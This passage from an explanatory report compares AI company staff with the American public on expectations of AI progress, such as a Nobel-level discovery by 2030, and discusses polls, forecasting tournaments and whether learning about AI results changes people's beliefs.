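| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
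| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

People's answers about their own work partly reflect their jobs, so a nurse and a programmer could agree completely about AI and still give very different answers. Job differences can't explain the gap on the Nobel question in the same way, because everyone was judging the same task.

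The 39% also overstates how many Americans expect such a discovery. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left them out. Including them would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. Staff could not choose "don't know", though they could skip questions.

Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories about the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff work with the newest models every day and report much larger time savings. But they chose to work for an AI company and gain financially if it succeeds. Reported time savings are also weak evidence, because the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged theirs.

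Past forecasts don't show which group is more likely to be right. People close to AI did better than generalists in the 2022 tournament, but even they thought olympiad gold by 2025 was unlikely. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, are almost unanimous that a very large advance is coming. The Nobel question will also be hard to score in 2030, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, where AI has made its most striking discoveries so far, and the prize committees often wait decades to honour a discovery.

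The public expects less than the staff members do, but its expectations are still high. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, much faster than usual, and the median staff member's answers implied growth of 17.1%.

### Does the public notice how fast AI is changing?

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. People can notice change without knowing any test scores, but the poll doesn't establish that they have noticed the progress the scores show. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. In that survey, 44% had heard a lot about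 chatbots, up from 28% in 2024, although about half still didn't use them.

The 64% figure is strong evidence that Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but much weaker evidence that they know how quickly it is improving, because "too fast" is a judgement about what ought to happen. Someone who thinks chatbots have barely improved since 2024 may still say AI is developing too fast because companies are putting it into schools and workplaces before anyone has agreed on rules, while someone who follows every benchmark may think the pace is about right.

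Public First's question in 2024 was closer to a question about speed alone. The pollster found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, a share about a fifth higher than the year before. However, the share who believed AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s hardly changed, from 56% in 2023 to 55% in 2024. Perhaps many of those surprised by the speed of progress had never had a definite date in mind, and so had none to bring forward.

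### Do people change their minds when they learn the results?

An experiment could test whether learning about AI results changes what people believe AI can do. Researchers would show a random half of a sample some recent results, such as a perfect IMO score with an explanation of the test, and then ask everyone what AI can do. Any sizeable difference between the halves would come from the information. Researchers would also want to repeat the question some weeks later, because people may repeat a fact they have just read without changing what they believe.

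Bryson Gillette's survey is suggestive, but it can't replace such an experiment. Among people with high quiz scores, 86% thought someone would develop AI that matches human experts, compared with 59% of those with low scores. High scorers were also more likely to see the possible extinction of humanity as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79% to 48%). But 53% of high scorers had a college education, compared with 22% of low scorers, so education could explain some of the difference. People who already worry about AI may also read more about it and so score higher.

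When Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's survey questions with 7,613 adults in September 2026, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in a month. Chance would rarely produce a five-point change in samples this large, but this was the largest change on any question, which makes chance a slightly more likely explanation. Nobody knows whether news of AI's discoveries caused the rise.

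Forecasters in 2022 are the clearest case of people reacting to a score. In the first round of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva's score of 50.3% was published around that time, and by the final round they had raised their forecasts a great deal. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The participants had also spent months debating with each other, which may explain part of the change.

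They were also trying hard to be accurate, unlike most people who see a headline, and even forecasters didn't always apply the lesson to other tests. A reader of Steinhardt's first report was surprised that Metaculus users' predicted date for an AI winning IMO gold had barely moved after Minerva's result, and wondered whether too few people were updating their forecasts. AI models reached the gold-medal standard three years later.
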